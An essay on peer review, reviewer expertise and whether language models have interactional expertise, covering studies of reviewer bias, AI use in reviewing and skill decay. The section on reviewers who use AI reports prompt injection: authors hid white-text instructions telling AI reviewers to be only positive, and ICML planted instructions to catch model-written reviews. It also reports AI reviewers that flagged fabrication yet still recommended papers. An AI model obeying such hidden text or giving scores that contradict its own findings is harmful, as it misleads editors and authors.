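Funders can look for reviewers whose expertise is closer to the proposal. According to *Responsibly organised application review creates base for high quality research funding*, the Academy of Finland can move an application to another research council's panel. If no suitable panel exists, it may ask two individual experts for separate statements. If panel members discover during the meeting that they lack the expertise, the Academy can request a statement afterwards, but this relies on members noticing the gap and being willing to admit it.

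Another approach is to have the reviewers learn. Grit Laudel (2006), in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel*, studied how reviewers assessed proposals from networks of research groups in different specialties. The proposals combined fields in a new way, so nobody was a peer in the usual sense. The procedure she describes gave applicants more power than usual and forced reviewers to learn about one another's fields. In effect, reviewers arrived with something like primary source knowledge of the unfamiliar parts, and conversation moved them some way towards interactional expertise.

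Collins spent years among physicists, and a review takes far less time, so the reviewers could not have acquired much interactional expertise. Laudel thought the procedure would work only where interdisciplinary research was already common and the fields were not too far apart. Under those conditions, reviewers probably share enough vocabulary to learn quickly.

In *Communicating and compromising on disciplinary expertise in the peer review of research* (2012), Katri Huutoniemi also treats disciplinary expertise as something panel members have to explain to one another and sometimes compromise on. She went further in *Interdisciplinarity as academic accountability* (2016), arguing that disciplines should have to submit their priorities and procedures to scrutiny from the rest of academia. Lamont's panellists avoided this kind of scrutiny when they agreed not to criticise one another's methods.

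Panelists' rule of deferring to a field's specialists prevents quarrels and protects small disciplines from large ones. But if a whole field has adopted a poor statistical habit, its specialists will not object, and a panel that defers to them will fund work that relies on it. A statistician from another department could use technical referred expertise to see the problem. The same statistician might also condemn a method that suits the field's unusual data, so outsiders' criticism is more useful as a question that specialists must answer than as a veto.

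### Closeness and severity

Several researchers have measured how scores change as the reviewer's own work gets closer to the topic. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition in medical research at a leading university. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The reviewers did not know who the applicants were. The researchers measured how far each proposal was from the reviewer's own work by comparing the subject headings attached to them.

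Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the lower scores from specialists can't be due to an administrator sending them the weakest or most difficult proposals, as might happen in an ordinary competition. Boudreau and colleagues argue that reviewers notice more problems in work they know well, and that the pattern does not fit reviewers protecting their private interests.

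In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016), Stephen Gallo and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary reviews, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications by 1,044 reviewers, who had rated their own expertise on each topic. Those who claimed more expertise were again harsher, although scores varied a great deal and the seniority of reviewer and applicant affected the relationship. Because the ratings were self-reported, harsher reviewers may have been more likely to call themselves experts. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Boudreau's experiment measured distance independently and found the same pattern.

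*Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites another study with a similar result but calls the evidence limited. It still says that some form of bias towards reviewers' own beliefs is likely to be widespread.

### Expertise against bias

A low score from a specialist might be more accurate than a high score from someone who missed the faults, but researchers can only check this if they know how good the proposals were. Danielle Li (2017) attempted this in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, linking about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health with the committees that assessed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's work.

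Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on their committee but differed in how many of these were permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. This avoided comparing applicants who were well known in the field with those who were not. She measured quality by later publications and citations on the subject of the application, for both funded and rejected applications.

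Bias and expertise should affect such data differently. If reviewers merely favour applicants close to them, those applicants will do better than others of equal quality, whether their proposals are good or bad. If reviewers know more about those applicants, the committee's decisions will follow quality more closely, so having close reviewers will help good applicants and hurt weak ones.

Li found that committees favoured applicants whose work their influential members had cited, but were also better at telling which of those applicants' proposals were good. The gain from this expertise slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. She estimated that treating these applicants like all the others would reduce the quality of the research funded by two or three per cent.

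Li's reviewers favoured people close to them, whereas Boudreau's and Gallo's were harsher on topics close to them. The two results are compatible, because reviewers can be strict about a subject they know and still think well of a person whose work they have used. Boudreau's reviewers did not know who the applicants were, so the study could hardly have detected favour towards particular people. Li's measure of quality also has a weakness. If cognitive particularism affects journals as well as grant committees, favoured applicants will publish more easily and collect more citations, which will make the reviewers' judgement look better than it was.

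A simple calculation shows when a close reviewer is worth having. Suppose a proposal deserves a certain score, and a reviewer's error has a constant part (bias) and a random part. Then

average squared error = bias² + variance of the random part

Suppose a specialist scores proposals in their own area on a ten-point scale, marking them one point too low on average, with a typical random error of one point. Their average squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. A reviewer from a more distant field has no bias but a typical random error of two points, which gives 0² + 2² = 4, so the specialist is the better judge. If the specialist's bias grows to two points, their average squared error rises to 2² + 1² = 5, and the distant reviewer is better.

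Averaging the scores of four distant reviewers would reduce their figure from 4 to 1, which is lower than the biased specialist's in either case. But this works only if their errors are independent, and four historians who read no Russian would all have missed the same eleven books.

A constant bias matters less when the same people mark everything, since it lowers every score equally and does not change the ranking. It does harm when only some proposals go to specialists. Based on the evidence from Boudreau and Gallo, a proposal that happens to reach a specialist will tend to score lower than an equally good one that does not. A funder could correct for this by recording how close each reviewer's expertise is to each proposal and comparing scores only among reviewers at a similar distance.

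### How often reviewers agree

Even specialists in the same area often disagree. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues copied the NIH review process and had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications. They found no agreement between reviewers of the same application, either in their scores or in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score. The result depended more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

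All 25 applications had eventually won funding. A sample that included weak applications would probably have produced more agreement.

Pier and colleagues had also asked whether a meeting helps. In *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), they set up four panels to discuss the same pool of applications. After the discussion, members of a panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other, so each panel was converging on its own view. An applicant therefore learns less from a panel's unanimity than it may seem, particularly if most members were deferring to one person.

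The largest tests of consistency come from machine learning, where conferences review full papers and matter as much as journals. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed about 43 submissions (26 per cent). The conference accepted about 22.5 per cent of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

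The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with nearly 900 papers, after the conference had grown several times over. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and rerunning the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Growth had not made decisions noticeably more arbitrary, even though the conference had to recruit many more reviewers.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, found no relation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were later cited. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a rough measure, as the retracted vaccine paper showed, but the finding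 is what one would expect if reviewing depends heavily on downward discrimination.

None of these experiments measured how far each reviewer's specialty was from the paper's topic. They show how much two groups of reviewers differ, but not how much of the difference comes from people judging work outside their specialty.

### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers who feel unqualified to judge a paper can now ask a language model for help. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated from word frequencies that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher when reviewers reported low confidence in their judgment, and when they submitted close to the deadline. The link with low confidence suggests that some reviewers use a model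 to make up for knowledge they lack, but it may only mean that reviewers who care less are more likely both to report low confidence and to use a model.

Reviewers' use of AI has grown quickly since then. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, analysed about 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another leading conference. It classed 21 per cent as entirely AI-generated, a figure that depends on the accuracy of its own detector. Around the same time the publisher Frontiers surveyed some 1,600 researchers, and more than half said they had used AI while reviewing. Many of them had used it to help write the report, which matters much less than letting it form the judgment.

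Some reviewers use AI even after agreeing not to. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in the submitted files for any language model to include particular phrases in its review. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use such models but whose reviews contained the phrases.

Authors have used the same trick for their own benefit. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to be only positive. Reviewers would not have seen the instructions when reading the paper, so any who pasted it into a chatbot might have unknowingly submitted praise the author had asked for.

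Giving reviewers AI help openly seems to work better. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), by Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. An AI system read reviewers' drafts and privately pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks. The reviewers, who had read the paper, still made the judgments themselves, and 27 per cent of those who received feedback revised their reviews.

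The AAAI conference gave each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting one AI-written review, labelled as such and without a score, alongside the human reviews. Joydeep Biswas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and on suggestions for research.

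Authors know their own papers better than any reviewer does, so they are likely to notice when a review misreads a paper, but less likely to notice a flaw the review missed, since they missed it themselves. The survey is therefore better evidence that the AI reviews described the papers correctly than that the reviews would have led to the right decisions.

### Papers written by AI

In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yutaro Yamada and colleagues at the company Sakana AI report submitting three papers written entirely by their AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

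Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the researchers had chosen the three papers from a larger number the system produced. They thought none of the three met the main conference's standard. The result shows that a machine-written paper could pass one round of ordinary review at a modest level. One acceptance out of three is also weak evidence about quality, because in the conference experiments two committees often disagreed about the same paper.

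A well-written but false paper is a harder problem for reviewers. Reviewers have long used style as a clue, as the physicists who dismissed John Clapham's paper did. Reviewers working outside their specialty have fewer other clues. Language models make it easy to write like a trained scientist, so style is no longer good evidence that a trained scientist wrote the paper.

In *BadScientist*, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would do better. They had one AI system invent papers without running any experiments and had other models review them. The invented papers often scored high enough for acceptance. In some cases the reviewing model flagged signs of fabrication but still recommended the paper, so its score did not reflect its criticism. According to Oxley, human panels tend to do the opposite and let faults dominate the score. An editor who uses AI reviews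 would do well to read the objections before the score, and to ask a specialist to check the underlying data whenever a review raises doubts about whether the experiments took place.

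## Whether language models have interactional expertise

A reviewer who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar method uses it as a physicist might have used Collins, as a source that can discuss the work without doing it. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They produce fluent answers about lasers, sheep farming or tennis without practical experience of any of them. That alone does not rule out interactional expertise, which does not require practical experience.

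In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that language models come nearer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, but objects that they get it from the internet and not from human societies. He cannot object that they have no bodies, because he spent years arguing against Dreyfus that someone can speak a field's language without having a practitioner's body.

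The dispute runs together three claims about models:

- **Fluency:** a model can discuss a field well enough to satisfy its specialists.
- **Judgment:** a model can tell, as specialists can, which claims and people in the field to take seriously.
- **Socialisation:** a model acquired these abilities by taking part in the life of the group.

Imitation games test fluency. Collins and Evans ask anyone claiming interactional expertise whether they know, without being told, which publications are credible. That question is closer to a test of judgment. Models trained only on text have plainly not been socialised among experts. For someone who wants to use a model, this matters mainly if it makes the model's fluency or judgment worse.

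### Growing up on the internet

Collins divides human socialisation into three stages. At home, children learn to speak and pick up basic moral ideas. At school they learn to write and learn their first technical concepts, and in higher education or at work they learn a specialist language. A model's training begins late in the school stage and uses only what people have put online.

Collins thinks the early stages of socialization work because they are narrow. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and he speculates that children learn from this that the world is stable and that statements about it can be true. Research groups are also small and careful about admitting strangers. The internet, by contrast, holds every opinion, and fringe opinions differ from the rest only in how often they appear. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and is raised entirely on the internet. He thinks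 this child, though conscious, would be like a language model in forming no stable picture of the world, so his argument does not depend on whether models are conscious.

Developers try to make up for this by having people rank a model's answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He found it unreliable. When he asked an early ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had a mistaken title and the wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two had titles altered from other people's books.

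A referee told Collins that his paper was already out of date because a later version of the model did not repeat these mistakes. Collins answered that a developer could fix the book titles by checking them against a list, without removing the tendency to fabricate. If something deeper had fixed the problem, he wanted to know what. That is a reasonable request, but it means that better performance alone can never count against his argument. He also admits that he is not immersed in AI and "wouldn't have a hope" in an imitation game about it. He claims authority only as an expert on human knowledge.

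In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury published *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*, which classifies 13 kinds of failure. Three concern reflexivity, which includes assessing one's own expertise before making a claim, four arise in dealing with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the paper argues that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" early in life, a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, while models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

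The paper gives an example of each kind of failure. These examples show that the failures occur, but not how often, or whether people do better. Many people in Dunning's studies also gave confident answers without a reliable basis.

### What specialists have not written down

Collins and Thorne apply the argument to science, where new ideas begin in conversation within small groups and are written down later. Their example is an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally stand a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a group whose laser worked would copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. They could do this without knowing the reason, which was that a shorter connecting wire has less inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current).

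Collins uses the term relational tacit knowledge for knowledge that people could put into words but have not yet. Once someone writes it down, a model can learn it, but by then the specialists have moved on to new topics. On this account, models will always be behind at the frontier, however good they become at everything else.

Collins and Thorne make the same argument about judgment. The physicists who dismissed John Clapham's paper relied on what they had picked up from colleagues, and no model takes part in those conversations. They concede that a model might reach a similar verdict, because fringe ideas and fringe journals are rare in the text it learns from, though they did not test this by giving a model the paper. But a rule based on rarity would also reject every radical idea when it first appears. Specialists can make the same mistake, as many did with Thomas Royen's proof.

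Models did well on settled questions. When Collins and Thorne asked nearly twenty models in 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, every answer was no. They attribute this to agreement in the written record, corrections by developers, or both. They plan to ask again as the literature grows through a research effort announced by the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If the answers change while specialists' opinion does not, that will be good evidence that the models' answers depend on the volume of text.

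So far, the models have done better than Thabo Mbeki did on AZT. A model trained on the whole literature is less likely to treat a settled dispute as open. So the judgment claim seems to hold where experts in a field have published their verdict, and Collins and Thorne's doubts apply mainly where they have not.

### Goats and cars after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne invented a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle to show that models fail on questions nobody has discussed. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who avoids revealing the car, opens box C to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because the chance that A holds the car is still one in three.

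| Box | Chance of the car | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|---|
| A, the first choice | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C, already open | 0 | 1 |

In the new version, survivors of an apocalypse play the game. They want a goat, because it gives milk and meat and a car is useless without petrol. A contestant should therefore stay with A, or ask for C if the rules allow it.

Around the last week of April 2025, Collins and Thorne put this version to 20 models. All 20 recommended switching to B, which is right on the probabilities but misses the change in what the contestant would want. The few that mentioned the apocalypse treated it as irrelevant. Collins and Thorne also had 14 replies from people and kept ten. All ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, though two wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to hold the car.

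The comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne had first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which would have shown them that the apocalypse was the point of the question. One of the four discarded replies was just "yes", which matched the models' answer, and another was just "no". The 20 models included six versions of ChatGPT and four of Gemini, so they were not 20 independent tests. Still, even if all four discarded replies are counted as failures, ten of the 14 people noticed something that no model did.

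Collins and Thorne believe that models appear to become cleverer because people publish solutions, which the models then absorb, or because developers insert solutions by hand, though they do not deny that better design and training also help. Their main example is from 2023, when Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall puzzle were made of glass. It still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. A year or so later, models were answering correctly, presumably because people had discussed Fraser's version online.

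But Collins tried another version, with ordinary doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered it perfectly. He and Thorne call this a puzzle. The result counts against their explanation, because it is hard to think of a written source for that answer.

They predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of its publication. Success would not show whether the models had relied on published solutions, because better reasoning could also explain it. A more informative test would give old and new models unpublished puzzles. If the new models did better, published solutions to those puzzles could not be the reason.

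A narrower explanation is what the paper calls overshadowing. A famous puzzle can dominate a model's answers so strongly that the model ignores a change in the wording. Someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the chance that it was alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, as in the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. Collins and Thorne accept that one could also describe the apocalypse result as overshadowing. If so, the result shows that models handle altered versions of famous puzzles badly, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle questions that resemble nothing in print.

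The test also required everyday understanding of what people need rather than specialist knowledge, so it has little bearing on whether a model can discuss gravitational waves with physicists.

### A model among the physicists

Collins and Thorne concede that they can imagine placing a model that handles speech among gravitational wave physicists, where it could pick up understanding from their conversation as Collins did. They say it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, but add that Collins lacks one too.

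This comes close to abandoning the argument that language models cannot, in principle, have interactional expertise. Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational wave physics if anyone does, so a model that lacked only what he lacks would have it too.

They still have two reservations. People learn a group's language through structured exposure, first in a family, then at school and then in a specialty, whereas a model would get its exposure haphazardly. They also think it would be dangerous to let models learn continually from speech in general. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but nobody would control what speech the models learned from, and developers could not correct so much new material afterwards.

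The main obstacle for language models may be their lack of access to closed groups rather than the absence of speech. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation. A group's private emails and meeting transcripts would therefore contain much of what they say is missing, though not the face-to-face contact that they think builds trust. A laboratory could give models access to such records.

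### Tacit knowledge inside the network

Some researchers argue that models already have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it but a structure corresponding to the rule guides its behaviour. This requires less than explicit knowledge, such as a database entry, but more than behaving as if one followed the rule. For example, the behaviour of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well, so one would have to examine its inner workings to find out which rule it uses.

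Davies set three conditions for a system to have tacit knowledge of a rule. The system's states must have meanings, those meanings must correspond to internal features that drive the processing, and the same internal structure must be at work in all the cases the rule covers. He denied that neural networks could meet these conditions, but Budding argues that language models can. Her evidence includes an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who located what seemed to be a model's record that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed it to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions then changed to match. For example, it placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower.

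Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* reports that she regards tacit knowledge in this sense as limited. Her definition also differs from Collins's, because hers concerns how a system stores what it has learned, while his concerns what a group's members know without having said it. The location of the Eiffel Tower is tacit for the model in her sense, even though guidebooks print it. So Budding's argument is a reply to the claim that models contain only surface statistics, but it does not show that models have picked up what physicists tell one another at conferences.

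An article in Scientific American takes nearly the opposite view, that models often match people's answers through processes unlike human reasoning. That may be true, but it cannot settle whether models are fluent in Collins's sense, because the judges in his own tests saw only his answers and did not consider how his brain had produced them.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the kind of tacit knowledge that interests Collins. The researchers used conversations between tutors and young children who had made a mistake in arithmetic, with replies from both novice and expert tutors. GPT-4o used the replies to write out the steps that expert tutors seemed to follow. The comparison was a three-step method that expert tutors had described in interviews.

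About 450 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Most had first trained with one of these sets of steps or with another set that GPT-4o had written without seeing the conversations. The steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own account did. So GPT-4o had described something about good tutoring that the experts had left out of their interviews. This is relational tacit knowledge, which Collins and Thorne say models cannot acquire until people write it down.

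One limit of this result is that GPT-4o also scored the replies, though the researchers compared a sample of its scores with those of experienced tutors. The model still depended on people, because it worked from records of what experts did, but it did not need anyone to explain the skill. A similar method might be able to infer from a research group's recorded discussions whom the specialists trust.

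### An answer nobody had published

A mathematical result from July 2026 is even harder to explain by better written sources. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that someone using the AI model Fable found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra. A short calculation can verify it. Collins and Thorne write that models fail as soon as they are asked new kinds of questions that people have not discussed in writing. Mathematicians had written a lot about this conjecture, but no published source could have supplied the counterexample.

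Their paper allows that machines may contribute to what Collins calls hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Checking a counterexample fits that description, since nobody needs to weigh the author's reputation. The result therefore refutes the broad claim that new questions defeat models, but not the narrower one about judging unsettled claims.

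People who contribute to a field can usually talk about their work, but AI now makes it possible to contribute a result that no one involved can discuss fluently. According to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI results often come from people who cannot answer questions about them or give talks.

### Specialists as judges

*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes the closest thing to an imitation game between a model and an expert. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the model. They then asked 425 participants to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

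Participants with no background in philosophy did little better than that. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, so they often mistook an old model's answer for his. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research on language models, notes that their score was above chance but lower than expected. Cardiff judges choose between two people, so their results are not directly comparable. Under a standard statistical model of such choices, being right 51 per cent of the time with five options corresponds to being right about 77 per cent of the time with two.

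This result supports only a modest version of the fluency claim. The judges could only read the answers, whereas a Cardiff judge can ask follow-up questions about a suspicious one. The model was also imitating one author from his published work, which is easier than speaking for a field. Philosophers do much of their work in writing, so a model trained on text misses less of philosophy than it would of laser building.

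Later models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, but those tests do not show whether a specialist would accept the model as a colleague.

To check their scoring, Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate replies to pupils without knowing which came from experts, novices or GPT-4o. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tutors' agreement about usefulness was 0.82 in both sets of replies, but their agreement about how human the replies sounded was only 0.64 and 0.58. Either the tutors had different ideas of what sounds human, or most of the replies sounded human enough that there was little to disagree about. Either way, sounding human would be a poor clue to who wrote a reply.

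A test closer to Collins's own would put a model in his place and ask it new questions. His rules excluded mathematics, where a current model may well be stronger than he was. The most important questions would be about people and unpublished work, such as which recent results colleagues doubt and why. If Collins and Thorne are right, the model would do well on the physics but badly on the questions about people and unpublished work. Collins might do badly on them too, since by 2015 he had lost touch with the field's newer members.

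## Whether interactional expertise survives without human practitioners

By 2015 Collins had fallen behind gravitational wave physics, but he could still ask the physicists what had changed. Collins and Evans suggest that fluency like his could not last if all the physicists stopped work. They call interactional expertise "parasitical", meaning that someone who speaks a practice language without doing the work depends on the talk of people who do it. Without regular contact with them, the language would "atrophy, or become distorted".

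The word goes back at least to the 2007 book, since the American Scientist reviewer quoted it. In 2015 Collins and Evans wrote that the idea still needed philosophical and practical testing.

### Why talk might need practice

Collins (2020) argues in *Interactional Imogen* that language depends on practice, because a field's specialists build their shared language by talking about their various jobs. People who only talked could never have created that language, because there would have been no work for them to talk about.

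This explains how a practice language begins, but it does not show that an existing one would decay without practitioners. For example, if everyone stopped playing tennis tonight, commentators would know as much about the game tomorrow as they do today.

A likely reason for decay is that nobody would correct mistakes. A commentator with a wrong idea about topspin will sooner or later hear a player contradict it, and players give up wrong ideas because their shots go out. Once nobody plays, a mistake that sounds right can spread. Knowledge could also be lost. If each generation of non-players passed on 90 per cent of the distinctions it learned (an invented figure, which good records would raise), 59 per cent would be left after five generations (0.9⁵). Practitioners forget things too, but when they forget something important their work goes wrong, and they have to rediscover it.

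Collins gives war as a possible example of what happens when people learn about a practice from those who have never done it. Soldiers who have fought at the front seem reluctant to describe it to people who have not, and much of the public talk about war is jingoistic. Collins calls this talk a kind of fake discourse that misleads young people into volunteering. But people who want recruits have a motive to distort the truth, so lack of contact with soldiers is not the only cause.

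The parasitism claim matters least in fields where most of the work is talking. Collins and colleagues have never settled where talk ends and practice begins in literary criticism. If everyone stopped writing novels, critics could still discuss the existing ones, and would risk losing only what they had learned from novelists about how to write one.

### Goddiksen's challenge

The claim has had one direct critic, Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*. He thought the distinction was fruitful but found inconsistencies in how Collins and Evans had written about it. As Reyes-Galindo and Duarte report his argument, science students learn from teaching assistants who are more likely to be "advanced interactional experts" than full practitioners. This bears on parasitism because, if he is right, people can learn a field's language from others who mostly just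 talk it.

Collins and Evans find this unconvincing, but neither their reply nor Reyes-Galindo and Duarte's addresses whether the language would decay without practitioners. Both replies say that students learn a weaker or different language from the one researchers speak, which could be true even if the students' language never got worse. Goddiksen's example does not settle the question either, because working researchers are usually nearby to write the courses and correct the textbooks.

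A more direct test would use a chain of people in which only the first had met a practitioner. The first, who had become fluent through talk alone, would teach a second, who would teach a third. Each would then play an imitation game. If Collins and Evans are right, the scores should fall along the chain, and faster than in a similar chain of practitioners.

### Forgetting and falling behind

Collins's answer about underground detectors in 2015 was out of date because the field had changed, not because he had forgotten what he knew. People can't fall behind a field that has stopped, but they can still forget what they knew about it.

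Individuals may forget a language slowly. In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, then stayed about the same for up to thirty years. School Spanish is much simpler than the language of a research specialty, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the language of an abandoned practice would be most at risk when the last people who had learned it from practitioners died.

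Skills can fade sooner. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined the results of 53 articles. After more than a year without use, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the typical person would do worse than about nine in ten people fresh from training. Cognitive tasks declined more than physical ones, which suggests that interactional expertise is at risk, since it consists of understanding.

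### Four situations

What happens to a practice language depends on who still does the work. Collins and Evans's claim has a consequence for each of the four cases below, though they have not worked through these cases themselves.

| Situation | Whose talk could refresh the language | What the parasitism claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People still practise, but machines do it better | Human practitioners | The language survives, but may not cover the machines' methods |
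| A few people practise as a hobby | The hobbyists | The language survives in a narrower form |
| Only machines practise, and they can talk about it | The machines | It depends on whether their talk comes from the work |
| Only records remain | Nobody | The language decays, and readers have primary source knowledge at best |

A single field can be in several of these situations at once. Gravitational wave physicists understand most of one another's jobs by talking to each other, so if machines took over designing lasers, the people who design mirrors would have to learn about lasers from the machines.

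Whether a practice can survive as a hobby depends a good deal on what it costs. People can keep hand weaving or sailing going at weekends, but a gravitational wave detector is too expensive to run as a hobby. Hobbyists also practise their own version of the work, so weekend sailors could keep alive the language of handling a small boat, but probably not that of commanding a fleet under sail.

### When people practise with AI help

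AI outperforming practitioners does not by itself threaten their language, because they don't have to be the best to talk about what they do. Chess players have kept playing and talking about chess long after computers began to beat them. The language is more at risk when people still do the work but rely on AI for part of it, because they may lose the skill their talk depends on.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI to point out possible growths and then used it for only some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three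 months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and other things changed too, including the workload. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. A comparison with centres that became equally busy without introducing AI would help to separate the effect of workload from that of AI.

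Even if AI caused the whole drop, the study measured only contributory skill. Doctors who miss more growths may still be able to discuss them with colleagues as well as before. Their discussions might get worse later, as they stop noticing differences between growths that they used to describe, but this is an inference. Researchers could test it by asking doctors to discuss recordings of difficult cases before and after they start using AI.

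An older study of pilots comes a little closer to testing understanding. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising failed instruments. This fits Arthur's finding that cognitive skills fade faster. The study also suggests that watching a machine work keeps people's understanding fresh only if they follow what it is doing.

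AI may also prevent newcomers from acquiring the understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The group with the assistant had finished the work slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

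A quiz is closer to a purely linguistic test than a colonoscopy is. But the developers took it right after one short task, so it does not show whether they would have caught up with more experience. If they did not, the people whose talk is supposed to keep a practice language alive would have less to say about the practice, even while working in it.

### Machines as the practitioners

In the parasitism claim, Collins and Evans refer to "those who engage in the practices" and do not say they must be human. If machines did all the work in a field and talked about it, people might learn the field's language from them, as Collins learned from physicists.

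Collins comes close to this question with heptapods, the seven-limbed aliens in the film *Arrival*. He asks whether a person who lived among them could learn to talk about their science, which he imagines is unlike any on Earth. If they spoke at frequencies that people cannot hear, a device could convert the sound. But if their brains were too different from ours, immersion would not help, just as it does not help cats and dogs. He concludes that any human group's culture is open to other humans in principle, but that we have no reason to think the same holds between species.

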